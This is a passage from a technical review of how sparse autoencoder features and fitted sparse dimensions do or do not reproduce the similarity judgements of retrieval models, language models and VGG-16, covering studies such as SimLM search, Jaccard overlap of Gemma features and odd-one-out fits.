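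The intruder test is also fairly easy because the intruder is a random passage, so a feature for a very broad theme can pass. Cai and colleagues give the example of a query about Marx's account of profit that retrieves a passage on surplus value. In a standard SAE, the two shared features are described as "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Both descriptions are clear and probably accurate, but they would fit thousands of other economics passages, so they don't explain why this one ranked highly.

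### Can people predict the ranking?

Park and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help people predict what SimLM does. Six graduate students in machine learning, none of them authors, took part in two experiments.

In the first test, each student saw one passage's features and their activations, and had to pick that passage out of ten. Students were right 94% of the time. The other nine passages were random, so knowing the general topic was often enough to find the right one.

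In the second experiment, the students saw a query and two passages, with the features of all three, and had to say which passage SimLM had ranked higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A passage counted as retrieved if SimLM placed it in the top thousand.

| Pair of passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two relevant passages, both retrieved | 0.903 |
| A relevant passage retrieved, a relevant passage missed | 0.938 |
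| An irrelevant passage retrieved, a relevant passage missed | 0.921 |

The last row is the most informative because it covers the pairs that the model ranked wrongly. Someone who ignored the features and chose the passage that better answered the query would pick the relevant one and fail. On the other pairs, ordinary judgement could be enough, since the model often ranks higher the passage that looks more relevant to a person. The students were 92% accurate on the model's mistakes, which suggests that they learned something about SimLM itself.

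The labels weaken this argument somewhat. Park and colleagues counted every passage without an official relevance label as irrelevant, but the assessors can't have judged all 8.8 million passages in the collection. Some of the "irrelevant" passages may have answered the query well, in which case the common-sense answer would have been right.

A more serious problem is that Park and colleagues do not report, in the main text or the appendix, how accurate the students were with the text alone. They conclude that their explanations help people to predict the model "more accurately", but the students saw the full text of the query and both passages next to the features. Without the text-only figure, nobody can tell how much of the 92% came from the features.

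The feature descriptions may not have mattered either. The display highlighted the features each passage shared with the query and showed a score for each feature. In the published example, the query is about the weather in Jamaica, and its strongest feature, "year-round tropical warm humid climate", scored 9.29 in one passage and 3.65 in the other. A student could have chosen the passage with the higher highlighted scores without reading the descriptions. Showing another group the same scores with the descriptions shuffled would have separated the effect of the descriptions from that of the scores.

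Park and colleagues calculated the scores by multiplying each activation by the feature's inverse document frequency (IDF), a weight that is large for rare features and close to zero for those active on nearly every passage. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, a feature described as "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" had by far the highest activation of those shown, 4.94, and IDF reduced it to 0.00. This weighting makes the list easier to read. Dropping such a feature does no harm if it is about equally active everywhere, because it then adds nearly the same amount to every similarity score. But if its activation varies between passages, it affects the ranking and the student never sees it.

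One of the paper's examples shows that a convincing explanation can fail to match the arithmetic. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and left the correct passage, about viruses needing a host, outside the top thousand. Park and colleagues attribute this to an immune-system feature that the query shares with the wrong passage but not with the correct one. But multiplying the listed activations for shared features gives the correct passage a total of at least 34.5 from two features, and the wrong passage 29.4 from three. The wrong passage also has a feature with the same description as one of the query's but a different number. If the two are the same feature, the wrong passage's total rises to 37.2. The listed values include IDF weights and leave out weaker features and all cross terms, so we can't tell from them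 why SimLM made this mistake. The immune-system feature may well be part of the reason, but its description makes the explanation look more complete than it is.

### Searching with the features alone

The features can also replace the embeddings altogether. Park and colleagues built a search engine that treats each feature as if it were a word and scores a document $d$ for a query $q$ by the features they share:

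$$s(q,d) = \sum_{i \,\in\, q \cap d} f_q(z_i)\, f_d(z'_i)\, \mathrm{idf}(i), \qquad \mathrm{idf}(i) = \log \frac{N}{1 + n_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages and $n_i$ is the number on which feature $i$ is active. The functions $f_q$ and $f_d$ level off, so doubling an activation that is already high adds little, and $f_d$ also adjusts for the document's total activation. The formula is adapted from BM25, a standard method for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. The formula contains no feature directions, so it has no cross terms. Park and colleagues also tried the plain product of activations without weighting.

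| What the search compares (MRR@10) | $k$ = 32 | $k$ = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| Rebuilt embeddings | 0.328 | 0.371 |
| Shared features, plain activations | 0.274 | 0.316 |
| Shared features, weighted | 0.343 | 0.368 |

Plain activations did clearly worse than the rebuilt embeddings, although both come from the same dictionary. The cross terms and the decoder's offset probably account for much of the gap. Some of it may also arise because the feature search kept only the 24 or 65 strongest features of each passage.

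Weighting the features recovered the loss, and with $k$ at 32 the weighted search beat the rebuilt embeddings. But SimLM doesn't use these weights, and they bring the results closer to what people consider relevant, not necessarily to SimLM's own ranking. Park and colleagues also tuned the formula's settings on the same MS MARCO development queries they used for these scores, so the weighted scores are somewhat optimistic.

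The features were a worse substitute for SimLM's embeddings on queries where word search did badly. For 988 of the 6,980 development queries, ordinary BM25 failed to place the relevant passage in its top thousand. On these queries, SimLM's MRR@10 was 0.185 and that of the weighted search with $k$ at 128 was 0.143, a loss of 23%, compared with 10% over all queries. The larger loss matters because the main advantage of embeddings over word search is matching meanings expressed in different words.

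Searching with SAE features can work better than searching with the original model's embeddings. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the vectors that retrieval models compute for each token, before the models combine them into one embedding per text, and ran BM25 on the resulting features. Over 15 collections, the average NDCG@10 rose from 0.415 to 0.474 for Contriever and from 0.521 to 0.526 for Nomic. On a benchmark designed to make single embeddings fail, ranking by Contriever's own scores put 3% of the relevant documents in the top twenty, while ranking by its features put 51% there.

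These are good results for search, but they count against the features as an explanation of the model's rankings, because a method that finds what the model missed isn't reproducing its ranking. The Nomic averages are almost equal, but the results for individual collections differ widely. The features raised the score from 0.813 to 0.885 on one collection of fact-checking claims and lowered it from 0.412 to 0.350 on another, about climate. This is partly because the token vectors contain information that the model loses when it combines them.

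The same caution applies to dictionaries trained to search well. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs for medical search with an extra term that rewards matching queries with relevant documents. On the collection used for this training, the sparse features beat the original embeddings at every sparsity level tested. *PUMA* (2026) comes closer to the replacement test, since its stated goal is to preserve the original rankings and one stage of training uses the original model's retrieval behaviour as a target. A later stage trains the encoder to match queries with the right items, which could make the rankings differ from the original model's.

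### Training on cosine distance

An ordinary SAE learns to minimise squared error, although most searches compare directions. Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025), in *The Future is Sparse*, built an SAE called CompresSAE that minimises the cosine distance between each embedding and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos(x, \hat{x})$$

The encoder first scales every embedding to length one. It then keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values, so activations can be negative. The decoder has no offset, so the cosine between two rebuilt embeddings depends only on their activations and the Gram matrix.

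CompresSAE therefore offers two kinds of search. The fast one compares the activations directly and ignores the cross terms. The slower one includes them and gives exactly the ranking that would be checked in the replacement test. In offline tests on a media catalogue of around 100 million items, the slower search gave the best accuracy for a given amount of storage. This agrees with the SimLM results, where comparing activations without the cross terms also did worse.

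Kasalický and colleagues then tried the fast search in a live recommendation service, with about 8.5 million users for each version. They compressed 768-dimensional embeddings into 32 active features out of 4,096, cutting storage to a twelfth. Users clicked on recommendations 1.35% less often with the compressed embeddings than with the originals. Clicks are an even less direct measure of the model's similarity behaviour than relevance judgements are, because users may be just as happy with different recommendations. The researchers' goal was compression, and they didn't name the features.

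The cosine loss penalizes changes in each embedding's direction separately, so it doesn't guarantee that the similarity between two embeddings is preserved. If an embedding and its reconstruction have a cosine of 0.99, the angle between them is about 8 degrees. Two embeddings can each turn by that much, so the angle between them can change by up to 16 degrees. A pair with an original cosine of 0.80 could end up anywhere between 0.60 and 0.94. Real errors partly cancel and will rarely be this bad, but a reconstruction cosine of 0.99 still can't replace a direct comparison of the rankings.

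### Embeddings of places and people

Studies of location embeddings in 2026 mostly tested only how closely rebuilt embeddings matched the originals. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studied AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that use satellite data to compute an embedding for every ten-metre square of land. With 16 active features, the best reconstructions had an average cosine with the original of 0.99 for AlphaEarth and about 0.95 for Tessera. If two reconstructions each have a cosine of 0.95 with their originals, the angle between them can differ from the original angle by up to 36 degrees.

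They also trained an SAE whose feature directions were random and fixed, so only the encoder could learn. On AlphaEarth, it left 22% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for the SAE with learned directions. Yet its features looked just as specific. In both SAEs, nearly nine in ten of the features that carried any signal matched at most one of 20 kinds of land, such as water or cropland, and most matched none. This measure of specificity depended on sparsity and did not separate the learned dictionary from the random one, although reconstruction error did.

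In one experiment that did involve distances, they trained a simple model to predict tree height, applied it to places far from its training data, and tested whether its errors were larger for places whose embeddings were further from the training examples. Distances between sparse activations ranked the errors better than distances between the original embeddings in 77 of 88 trials on AlphaEarth. There was no clear gain when predicting elevation. A random sparse code helped as much as the SAE with tree height on AlphaEarth, so the learned features weren't the cause. Whatever the cause, the gain means that the sparse activations rank distances differently from the embeddings, which helps spot errors but isn't faithful to the model.

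Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026), in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, studied models that turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. Their SAEs explained 92% to 99% of the variance for SatCLIP and Climplicit but only 52% to 65% for GeoCLIP. GeoCLIP's features were also less coherent, in that the places activating a feature looked less alike and were further apart. Good reconstruction and clear features therefore went together, unlike in the SimLM results, but Betti and colleagues compared models at a fixed sparsity setting, while Park and colleagues changed the sparsity for one model. An embedding that is easy to break into parts may allow both good reconstruction and clear features, even if adding active features improves one at the expense of the other. In their main analysis, Betti and colleagues did not test whether nearby embeddings stay nearby after rebuilding.

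In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested rankings in a different way, using users of shops and film services. They gave a language model a description of an audience, such as "pet owner", and asked it which named features were relevant. They then ranked users by their activations on those features and checked the top of the list against purchases, viewing histories and survey answers. Lift measures how many times more common users who fit the description were at the top of the list than in the whole population.

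| Data and method | Variance unexplained | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping categories, SAE | 0.075 | 1.93 |
| Shopping categories, FastICA | 0.083 | 1.86 |
| Shopping categories, K-means | 0.388 | 1.85 |
| Films (BERT4Rec embeddings), SAE | 0.032 | 2.38 |
| Films (BERT4Rec embeddings), K-means | 0.108 | 2.41 |

FastICA splits embeddings into statistically independent components, and K-means describes each user by how close they are to a set of cluster centres. On the shopping data, K-means left about five times as much variance unexplained as the SAE, but its lift was only slightly lower. On the film data, it reconstructed the embeddings worse than the SAE but ranked users about as well. The SAE had a clearer lead for two life events, having a baby and moving house, with an average lift of 5.30, against 4.75 for FastICA and 4.29 for K-means.

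Reconstruction error was therefore a weak predictor of how well the named features ranked users. But this result doesn't measure how well the features reproduce the model's own rankings. The user embeddings contain no text, so the original model has no ranking for "pet owner" to compare with the features' ranking. It does have nearest neighbours for every user, and a replacement test would check whether those stay the same when the embeddings are rebuilt.

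## Comparing inputs by the features they share

When researchers use a dictionary to explain why a model treats two inputs as similar, they usually list the features that are active in both. Rebuilt embeddings contain much more information than this list, including how strong each activation is and which way each feature points. The overlap test represents each input only by the set of its active features, scores pairs of inputs by how much their sets overlap, and checks whether these scores agree with the model's cosine similarities.

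The usual score is Jaccard overlap, the number of features that two active sets $S$ and $S'$ share divided by the number in either (Tversky's ratio model with both weights set to one):

$$J(S, S') = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

Suppose three words have these active sets:

| Word | Active features |
|---|---|
| robin | noun, bird, garden, song |
| penguin | noun, bird, ice, swimming, zoo |
| shovel | noun, garden, tool |

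"Robin" and "penguin" share two of seven features, a Jaccard overlap of 0.29. "Robin" and "shovel" share two of five, an overlap of 0.40, so the odd one out is "penguin". A model's own choice could easily differ, because the "bird" feature may be very strong in both birds while "garden" is barely active in "robin" and "shovel". Jaccard overlap counts the two features equally.

Having fewer features also raises the shovel's score. If one input has 60 active features and another has 150, their overlap can't exceed 0.40, even if the larger set contains every feature in the smaller one. The score also leaves out the cross terms.

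### Clustering words by shared features

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) applies the overlap test to single words. The words come from *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), which digitised three psychology studies from the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash.

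Shani and colleagues used the data to compare more than 40 language models with people. They clustered the items by their embeddings and found that the clusters matched the human categories fairly well. They also ranked the items in each category by cosine similarity to the category's name, but this ranking matched human typicality less well, with a correlation of 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text.

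Bolik and colleagues asked whether feature overlap would do better than cosine. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and took the model's internal vectors at the word's tokens. When a word had several tokens, they averaged its vectors for the cosine score and pooled the features active on any of its tokens for the overlap score. A three-token word can therefore have up to three times as many features as a one-token word, which limits their overlap for reasons unrelated to meaning.

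Most of the results come from five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each model had six SAEs, covering two sizes (about 16,000 and 262,000 features) and three levels of sparsity. The sparsest SAEs had about 10 to 20 active features per token and the least sparse had 60 to 150. The researchers also tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

They grouped the words with K-medoids, a clustering method that needs only the distance between each pair of items (here, one minus the similarity). They then compared the clusters $V$ with the human categories $U$ by adjusted mutual information (AMI):

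$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U;V) - \mathbb{E}[I(U;V)]}{\max\big(H(U), H(V)\big) - \mathbb{E}[I(U;V)]}$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much an item's cluster reveals about its category. $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the amount expected from random clusters of the same sizes, and the entropy $H$ sets the maximum. The AMI is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The table gives each method's AMI at its best layer.

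| Model | Cosine | Overlap, best SAE | Overlap, worst SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.379 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 | 0.367 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.357 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 | 0.271 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 | 0.295 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 | 0.289 |

Overlap usually recovered the categories less well than cosine. It did better with four of the 30 Gemma SAEs, all on the three largest models and by at most 0.05. Picking the best of six SAEs after seeing the results also favours overlap, so these four cases are weak evidence that overlap is ever the better measure.

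All four winners were among the least sparse SAEs. For every Gemma model and both dictionary sizes, the least sparse SAE beat the sparsest. One reason may be that short feature lists give coarse scores. Two inputs with 15 active features each can share only 0 to 15 features, which allows 16 possible overlaps, so many pairs will tie. The less sparse SimLM dictionaries also preserved that model's rankings better.

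The comparison between cosine and overlap is probably more reliable than the absolute AMI values, because Bolik and colleagues used the same clustering for both. For the input embeddings, which a model looks up before processing any context, they found an AMI of only 0.06 to 0.12, whereas Shani and colleagues had found an average of about 0.45. Bolik and colleagues described their result as consistent with the earlier work, but it doesn't appear to be. Shani and colleagues used a different clustering method, k-means, which may account for some of the gap.

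### Typicality and the model's own ranking

Overlap did no better on typicality. Bolik and colleagues ranked the items in each category by how many features they shared with the category's name, again using the Jaccard score. They plot the correlations with human ratings by category and layer, and describe them as fluctuating around zero for most categories, as was also true of cosine. Correlations were stronger for "crime", but for many models the cosine correlation in that category was negative.

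Bolik and colleagues call the result surprising because SAE features are supposed to be closer to human concepts than raw embeddings are. But the result is weak evidence about whether the features are faithful to the model. The model's own cosine similarities don't follow human typicality either, so an overlap score that followed typicality would have to differ from them.

The more relevant comparison is between the overlap ranking and the cosine ranking from the same layer. Their correlation was reliably positive across the SAEs. The researchers call it strong, though it was not close to one. Some agreement was inevitable because the encoder computes the activations from the same vectors used for the cosine. Overlap agreed less reliably with similarities between the model's input embeddings. That correlation was mostly positive for Gemma but around zero for GPT-2 and Llama.

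This is a hard test of overlap, because a category has only about 31 items on average and they are all fairly similar. Small errors can reorder "hawk" and "falcon" without affecting the much larger difference between "hawk" and "chair". The clustering results don't show how well overlap and cosine agree, because they compare each method with human categories. Two methods can score 0.45 against the same categories and still group the words differently. Calculating the AMI between the cosine clusters and the overlap clusters would measure their agreement directly, without human labels.

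The correlation may be imperfect because overlap discards the sizes of the activations, the directions of the features and the reconstruction error, and because it pools tokens differently from cosine. Repeating the ranking with reconstructed embeddings, and then with activation sizes but no feature directions, would show which omission matters most.

### Adding an adjective

If features worked like a list of properties, putting "yellow" in front of "shovel" would add some features and remove none, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The set of features active for the phrase would then be roughly the union of the sets for the two words.

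Under ideal conditions, the features an SAE activates for two underlying factors together can largely match the union of those it activates for each factor alone. Bolik and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on simulated embeddings, built as sums of known, nearly perpendicular directions. In the smaller simulations, with 50 dimensions, the Jaccard overlap between the two sets was typically between 0.8 and 1. In larger simulations, the overlap was low when the SAE had far too few features and rose sharply as the dictionary grew.

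For the test on real models, they built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun and adding up to five adjectives in front of it. They compared the features active on the noun's own tokens before and after. These models read from left to right, so an adjective before the noun can change the noun's vector. With $S_0$ as the noun's original active set and $S_k$ as its active set after $k$ adjectives, the loss rate is

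$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

The numerator counts the features in $S_0$ that are missing from $S_k$. The loss rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It was lower in early layers and, with a single adjective, levelled off at around 50% in deep layers. Going from one adjective to five typically added about 20 percentage points, and the first adjective usually caused the largest single loss.

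Losses of this size greatly reduce overlap. If "shovel" has 100 active features, and adding "yellow" removes 50 of them and introduces 50 others, the overlap between "shovel" and "yellow shovel" is 50/150, or 0.33. If adding "yellow" introduced 50 features without removing any, the overlap would be 100/150, or 0.67.

Bolik and colleagues point out that TopK SAEs can't pass this test, because each newly active feature has to replace an old one. Their GPT-2 SAEs use TopK, so some of the feature loss in them results from this rule. The Gemma SAEs use thresholds instead, which allow the number of active features to grow, but they lost features too.

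The test shows that active sets don't behave like lists of properties. It doesn't show that overlap misrepresents the model, because the loss rate compares the features with people's expectations, not with the model's own similarity scores. If the cosine between the noun's two vectors also fell sharply, the lost features would reflect a real change in the model, but if it stayed close to one, the overlap would be misleading.

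Some of the loss may also have little to do with the adjective's meaning, since the noun now comes one word later and no longer follows "a", and some features may respond to that. This would fit the large effect of the first adjective. A control with a nearly empty modifier, such as "a certain shovel", would help separate this effect from that of the adjective's meaning.

### Why the noun's features disappear

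Bolik and colleagues considered several explanations, including interference. The adjective's features point partly against some of the noun's features, so adding them could push the noun's features below their thresholds. To test this, they added as many as 2,000 randomly chosen feature directions to the noun's vector, scaling the sum of these directions to the vector's original length, and counted how many of the noun's features were lost.

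In the Gemma models, positive additions caused losses about as large as the real ones at some layers, mainly early and middle ones. But real losses generally increased with depth, unlike the simulated ones. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, both positive and negative additions caused heavy losses, although the real loss rates were similar in all the models. The researchers conclude that interference may contribute but is unlikely to be the main cause.

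The simulated additions were also very large. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns the original vector by 45 degrees, and one adjective may well turn it much less. The experiment may therefore overstate how much interference an adjective causes.

Another explanation is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Suppose the model represents "shovel" as $t + s$ and "rake" as $t + r$, where $t$ stands for "tool" and $s$ and $r$ for what is particular to each. All three are perpendicular unit vectors. If the dictionary contains all three, the two words share the "tool" feature. Their overlap is 1/3 and their cosine is 0.5.

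The L1 penalty can change this because it favours lower total activation. Representing "shovel" with two features requires a total activation of 2, while a single feature pointing along $t + s$ requires only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. If the SAE learns this combined feature, "tool" stays off for shovels but remains active for rakes. The two words then share no features, and their overlap falls to zero. Their cosine is still 0.5, but all of it now comes from the cross term between "tool" and the combined feature. A person comparing the two words' feature lists would see no reason for the similarity.

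An adjective could trigger the same effect if a narrow feature for "toy shovel" replaced the one for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause because the Gemma SAEs showed broadly the same trends as the others, despite being Matryoshka SAEs, a type designed to reduce absorption. During training, a Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the embedding using only a small group of features, then using a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This encourages general features to stay active.

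That evidence is weaker than it looks because all the Gemma SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs and none of the others were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the SAE type from the effect of the model. Training both types on the same model would be a much better test.

The researchers also checked whether the lost features had been active earlier in the model's processing. They applied the SAE for the layer where a feature disappeared to vectors from earlier layers. In Gemma and GPT-2, the share of lost features that had been active earlier generally peaked at 50% to 80% in the middle layers. It was about 40% in Llama and about 80% in Mistral, for which SAEs existed at only a few layers. Many of these features had been active on the noun itself. The model may have used them before they disappeared, and an active set taken from one layer would not show that. Earlier use can't explain the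 loss of features that showed no sign of earlier activity. An SAE may also be inaccurate on vectors from layers on which it wasn't trained.

Finally, they looked at the encoder's output before it sets low values to zero. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost features that had been active earlier had values close to zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. In Mistral, almost all were negative. So features don't all disappear in the same way, and counting the lost features doesn't show the difference.

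The loss rate also gives a weakly active feature the same weight as a strong one. If most of the lost features were only just active, losing half the features might barely affect the cosine. Weighting each loss by the feature's original activation would show whether the noun's strongest features remain active.

The lost features had only slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed active, and the ranges overlapped. Features that nobody could describe therefore can't explain most of the instability.

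### Using shared features to sort documents

Feature overlap can still produce sensible groups of texts. Bolik and colleagues compared 30,000 short extracts from The Pile, a large text collection, by counting the features shared by their best-matching tokens. One group consisted of Wikipedia pages that list the meanings of a name. All of them contained "may refer to", but the overlap was highest on the names, which differed from page to page. The features evidently captured a name's role as well as the name itself. These examples show that the groups are recognisable, but they don't show that the groups match the model's nearest neighbours.

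Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, developed this kind of comparison into a set of tools for analysing documents. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features, and keep each feature's highest activation on any token. To cluster documents, they reduce these values to active or inactive and calculate the Jaccard overlap for every pair of documents.

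In a test of the clusters, a language model wrote a description of each one, then sorted the documents again using only the descriptions. The share of documents that returned to their original cluster was similar for SAE features and ordinary embeddings, but it varied more between clusters with SAE features.

Features have the advantage of letting a researcher choose which ones to compare. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 answers to school mathematics problems using only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". The clusters reflected how the answers were written, such as whether they used "first" and "then" or "so" and "since". Ordinary embeddings grouped the same answers by subject, such as money or time, even when the embedding model had instructions to focus on reasoning style.

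They measured how tightly each cluster held together in ordinary embeddings, using a z-score relative to random groups of documents, where lower means tighter. The feature clusters scored between −2 and −4, and the ordinary clusters between −16 and −46. They count it as a strength that the feature clusters are almost random in the ordinary embeddings, since this means the features found a different structure. In a test of whether features explain that embedding model's similarities, the same scores would be a failure.

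Overlap also depends on how finely the dictionary divides each subject. In two sets of tweets, neither the features nor the ordinary embeddings recovered the labelled sentiments and emotions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an SAE may learn many features for sadness and only a few for surprise. Overlap would then separate kinds of sadness more sharply than it separates sadness from surprise. The model's own similarity scores may not give the two emotions the same relative weight as overlap does.

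The researchers also searched for documents that matched a description, such as a chatbot answer stuck in a loop. They picked the features whose labels fitted the description and ranked documents by a weighted sum of those features' activations. The strongest baseline used OpenAI embeddings and a language model that wrote example phrases for each query. The scores are mean average precision, which is 1 if every relevant document ranks above every irrelevant one.

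| Documents | OpenAI embeddings with example phrases | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 |

The features did better on four of the six collections, though only slightly on the biology abstracts. For the query about loops, plain OpenAI embeddings retrieved texts about repetition, while the features retrieved texts that were themselves repetitive.

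None of this shows that the features reproduce a model's similarity behaviour. The features came from Llama, but the embeddings they were compared with came from other models, and a language model judged relevance by reading the documents. A fidelity test would compare the feature overlap between two documents with the cosine between Llama's own vectors for them. Choosing features to suit a query also deliberately departs from overall similarity, which is why it is useful.

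Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows more directly that two documents can share a clearly described feature without the embedding model placing them any closer together. They trained classifiers to predict from a document's ordinary embedding whether each SAE feature was active in it. Equally common features differed in how easy they were to predict, but the most and least predictable had similar interpretability scores. "References to color in programming or styling contexts" was among the least predictable, although its label scored 100%.

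## Learning sparse dimensions from the model's own choices

SAE training doesn't use similarity judgements, so researchers can only check afterwards whether the features account for a model's similarities. They can also start with the judgements, by treating the model as a participant in a psychology experiment, collecting millions of its odd-one-out choices and fitting a small set of sparse dimensions that predict them. Because the dimensions are fitted to these choices, it is no surprise when they predict them well. It is less certain that they predict new choices, have accurate names or resemble anything the model uses.

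The method was first used to study people. For *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Pereira and colleagues (2019) showed online workers three objects at a time, from a set of 1,854, and asked which was least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing any pair. People may group tomato and milk as foods when the third object is a table, but may group milk with the third object when it is wine. The workers judged about 1.45 million triplets, just over 0.1% of all possible ones. The objects and their photographs come from the THINGS database, which now includes 4.7 million such human choices.

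### From choices to dimensions

With a network, the researcher calculates the choices from its embeddings. The pair with the largest dot product stays together:

$$\{a, b\} = \underset{\{p,q\} \subset \{i,j,k\}}{\arg\max} \; x_p \cdot x_q$$

Only the outcome goes into the next step, so the fit never sees the embeddings or the sizes of the dot products. It gives each item $i$ a list of weights $y_i$, one per dimension, none of them negative. The softmax function turns these weights into the probability that $i$ and $j$ stay together and $k$ is left out:

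$$P(\{i,j\} \mid i,j,k) = \frac{e^{\,y_i \cdot y_j}}{e^{\,y_i \cdot y_j} + e^{\,y_i \cdot y_k} + e^{\,y_j \cdot y_k}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices probable while keeping most weights at or near zero. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) describe the standard method, SPoSE. Its loss adds the negative logarithm of each chosen pair's probability to an L1 penalty on the weights. They started with 90 randomly initialized dimensions, set aside a tenth of the triplets for testing, and deleted every dimension whose weights were all below 0.1 after training, which left 66 dimensions for the human choices.

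Suppose a fit has produced these weights for three photographs:

| Photograph | Food | Red | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Banana | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The dot product is 2.1 for strawberry and banana, 1.2 for strawberry and fire engine, and 0 for banana and fire engine. The softmax gives these pairs probabilities of 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08, so the fire engine is the most likely odd one out. If the model left out the fire engine, this triplet adds 0.42 to the loss. If it left out the banana, the triplet adds 1.32, and training would strengthen "red" or weaken "food".

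The fitted score has no cross terms, because each dimension is multiplied only by itself. Any part of the model's similarities from overlapping feature directions must therefore show up as a shared dimension or be lost. Because the weights are non-negative, one dimension can't cancel another. This constraint also helps to fix the axes, since rotating the weights would preserve every dot product but usually make some weights negative.

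People sometimes answer the same triplet differently, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. A network's choices are computed from dot products and are the same every time, so a complete account of them would predict every choice.

### Seventy dimensions for VGG-16

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took its embeddings, each with 4,096 numbers, from the layer just before the output. VGG-16 cannot answer an odd-one-out question, so its "choices" are a summary of its similarity scores.

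The researchers used 24,102 photographs, 13 for each THINGS object. These allow about 2.3 trillion triplets, from which they drew 20 million at random. They fitted the dimensions with VICE, which Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues published in 2022. It uses a prior, rather than an L1 penalty, to pull most weights to zero while leaving the rest free to vary widely. The researchers started with 150 dimensions, pruned those that mattered for very few images, and repeated the fit from 32 random starting points to find the most reproducible result. That result had 70 dimensions, and the same procedure gave 68 for the human choices.

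The researchers then estimated the similarity of two images as the probability that they stay together, averaged over possible third images. These estimates explained 84.03% of the variance in the network's own image similarities. Twenty million triplets contain at most 60 million different pairs, about a fifth of the 290 million possible pairs of photographs. Most pairs were therefore not in the triplets used for fitting, so the result is evidence of generalisation, though only to new pairs of familiar images.

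The result is weak evidence about close comparisons. Only about one random triplet in 670 contains two photographs of the same object, or some 30,000 of the 20 million, so the fit relied almost entirely on broad contrasts, such as two foods and a tool. Seventy dimensions may be enough for those contrasts but too few to find an image's nearest neighbours or to rank 13 photographs of dogs.

The fit gives weights only for the images included in it. To extend the dimensions to new images, the researchers used a linear regression to predict each dimension from the 4,096 activations. The $R^2$ was above 75% for every dimension and above 85% for most.

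### What drives a dimension and what drives a choice

With the regression in place, the researchers could change an image and watch the dimensions respond. They tested whether each dimension tracked the property that people had named:

- They drew heat maps with Grad-CAM, a standard technique that marks the parts of an image with the most influence on a result. The marked parts fitted the dimensions' labels.
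- They produced 100,000 images from random inputs with an image generator, kept those that scored highest on a dimension and adjusted them to score higher still. The resulting images showed the labelled property.
- They edited single properties of photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black, making bottles more curved or changing the background behind a manhole. The relevant dimensions mostly rose or fell as expected.

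These tests show that the labelled property raises the dimension. They don't show that nothing else does.

To find out which dimension drives a choice, the researchers removed one dimension at a time from the fitted weights and recalculated the softmax. Doing the same for the strawberry, banana and fire engine gives:

| Dimension removed | Probability of leaving out the fire engine |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
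| Food | 0.19 |
| Red | 0.80 |
| Vehicle | 0.65 |

"Food" drives this choice and "red" works against it. "Vehicle" makes no difference because only one of the photographs has it.

Across 10 million triplets, VGG-16's most influential dimension was usually visual or a mix of visual and semantic, while people's was usually semantic. In many triplets, the network and the people made the same choice for different reasons, which agreement scores alone can't show.

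The removal changes only the fitted weights, not VGG-16, so it identifies what drives the *prediction* of a choice, not necessarily the choice itself. The prediction could depend on a dimension that people would call "food" even if the network paired the strawberry with the banana because food photographs tend to have plain backgrounds.

### When a label fits only the clearest examples

VGG-16's dimensions were interpretable by the usual standards. Raters found the nature of only 8.57% of them unclear, compared with 7.35% of the human dimensions, and the image tests supported the labels. The study's main warning comes from comparing the network's dimensions with the human ones.

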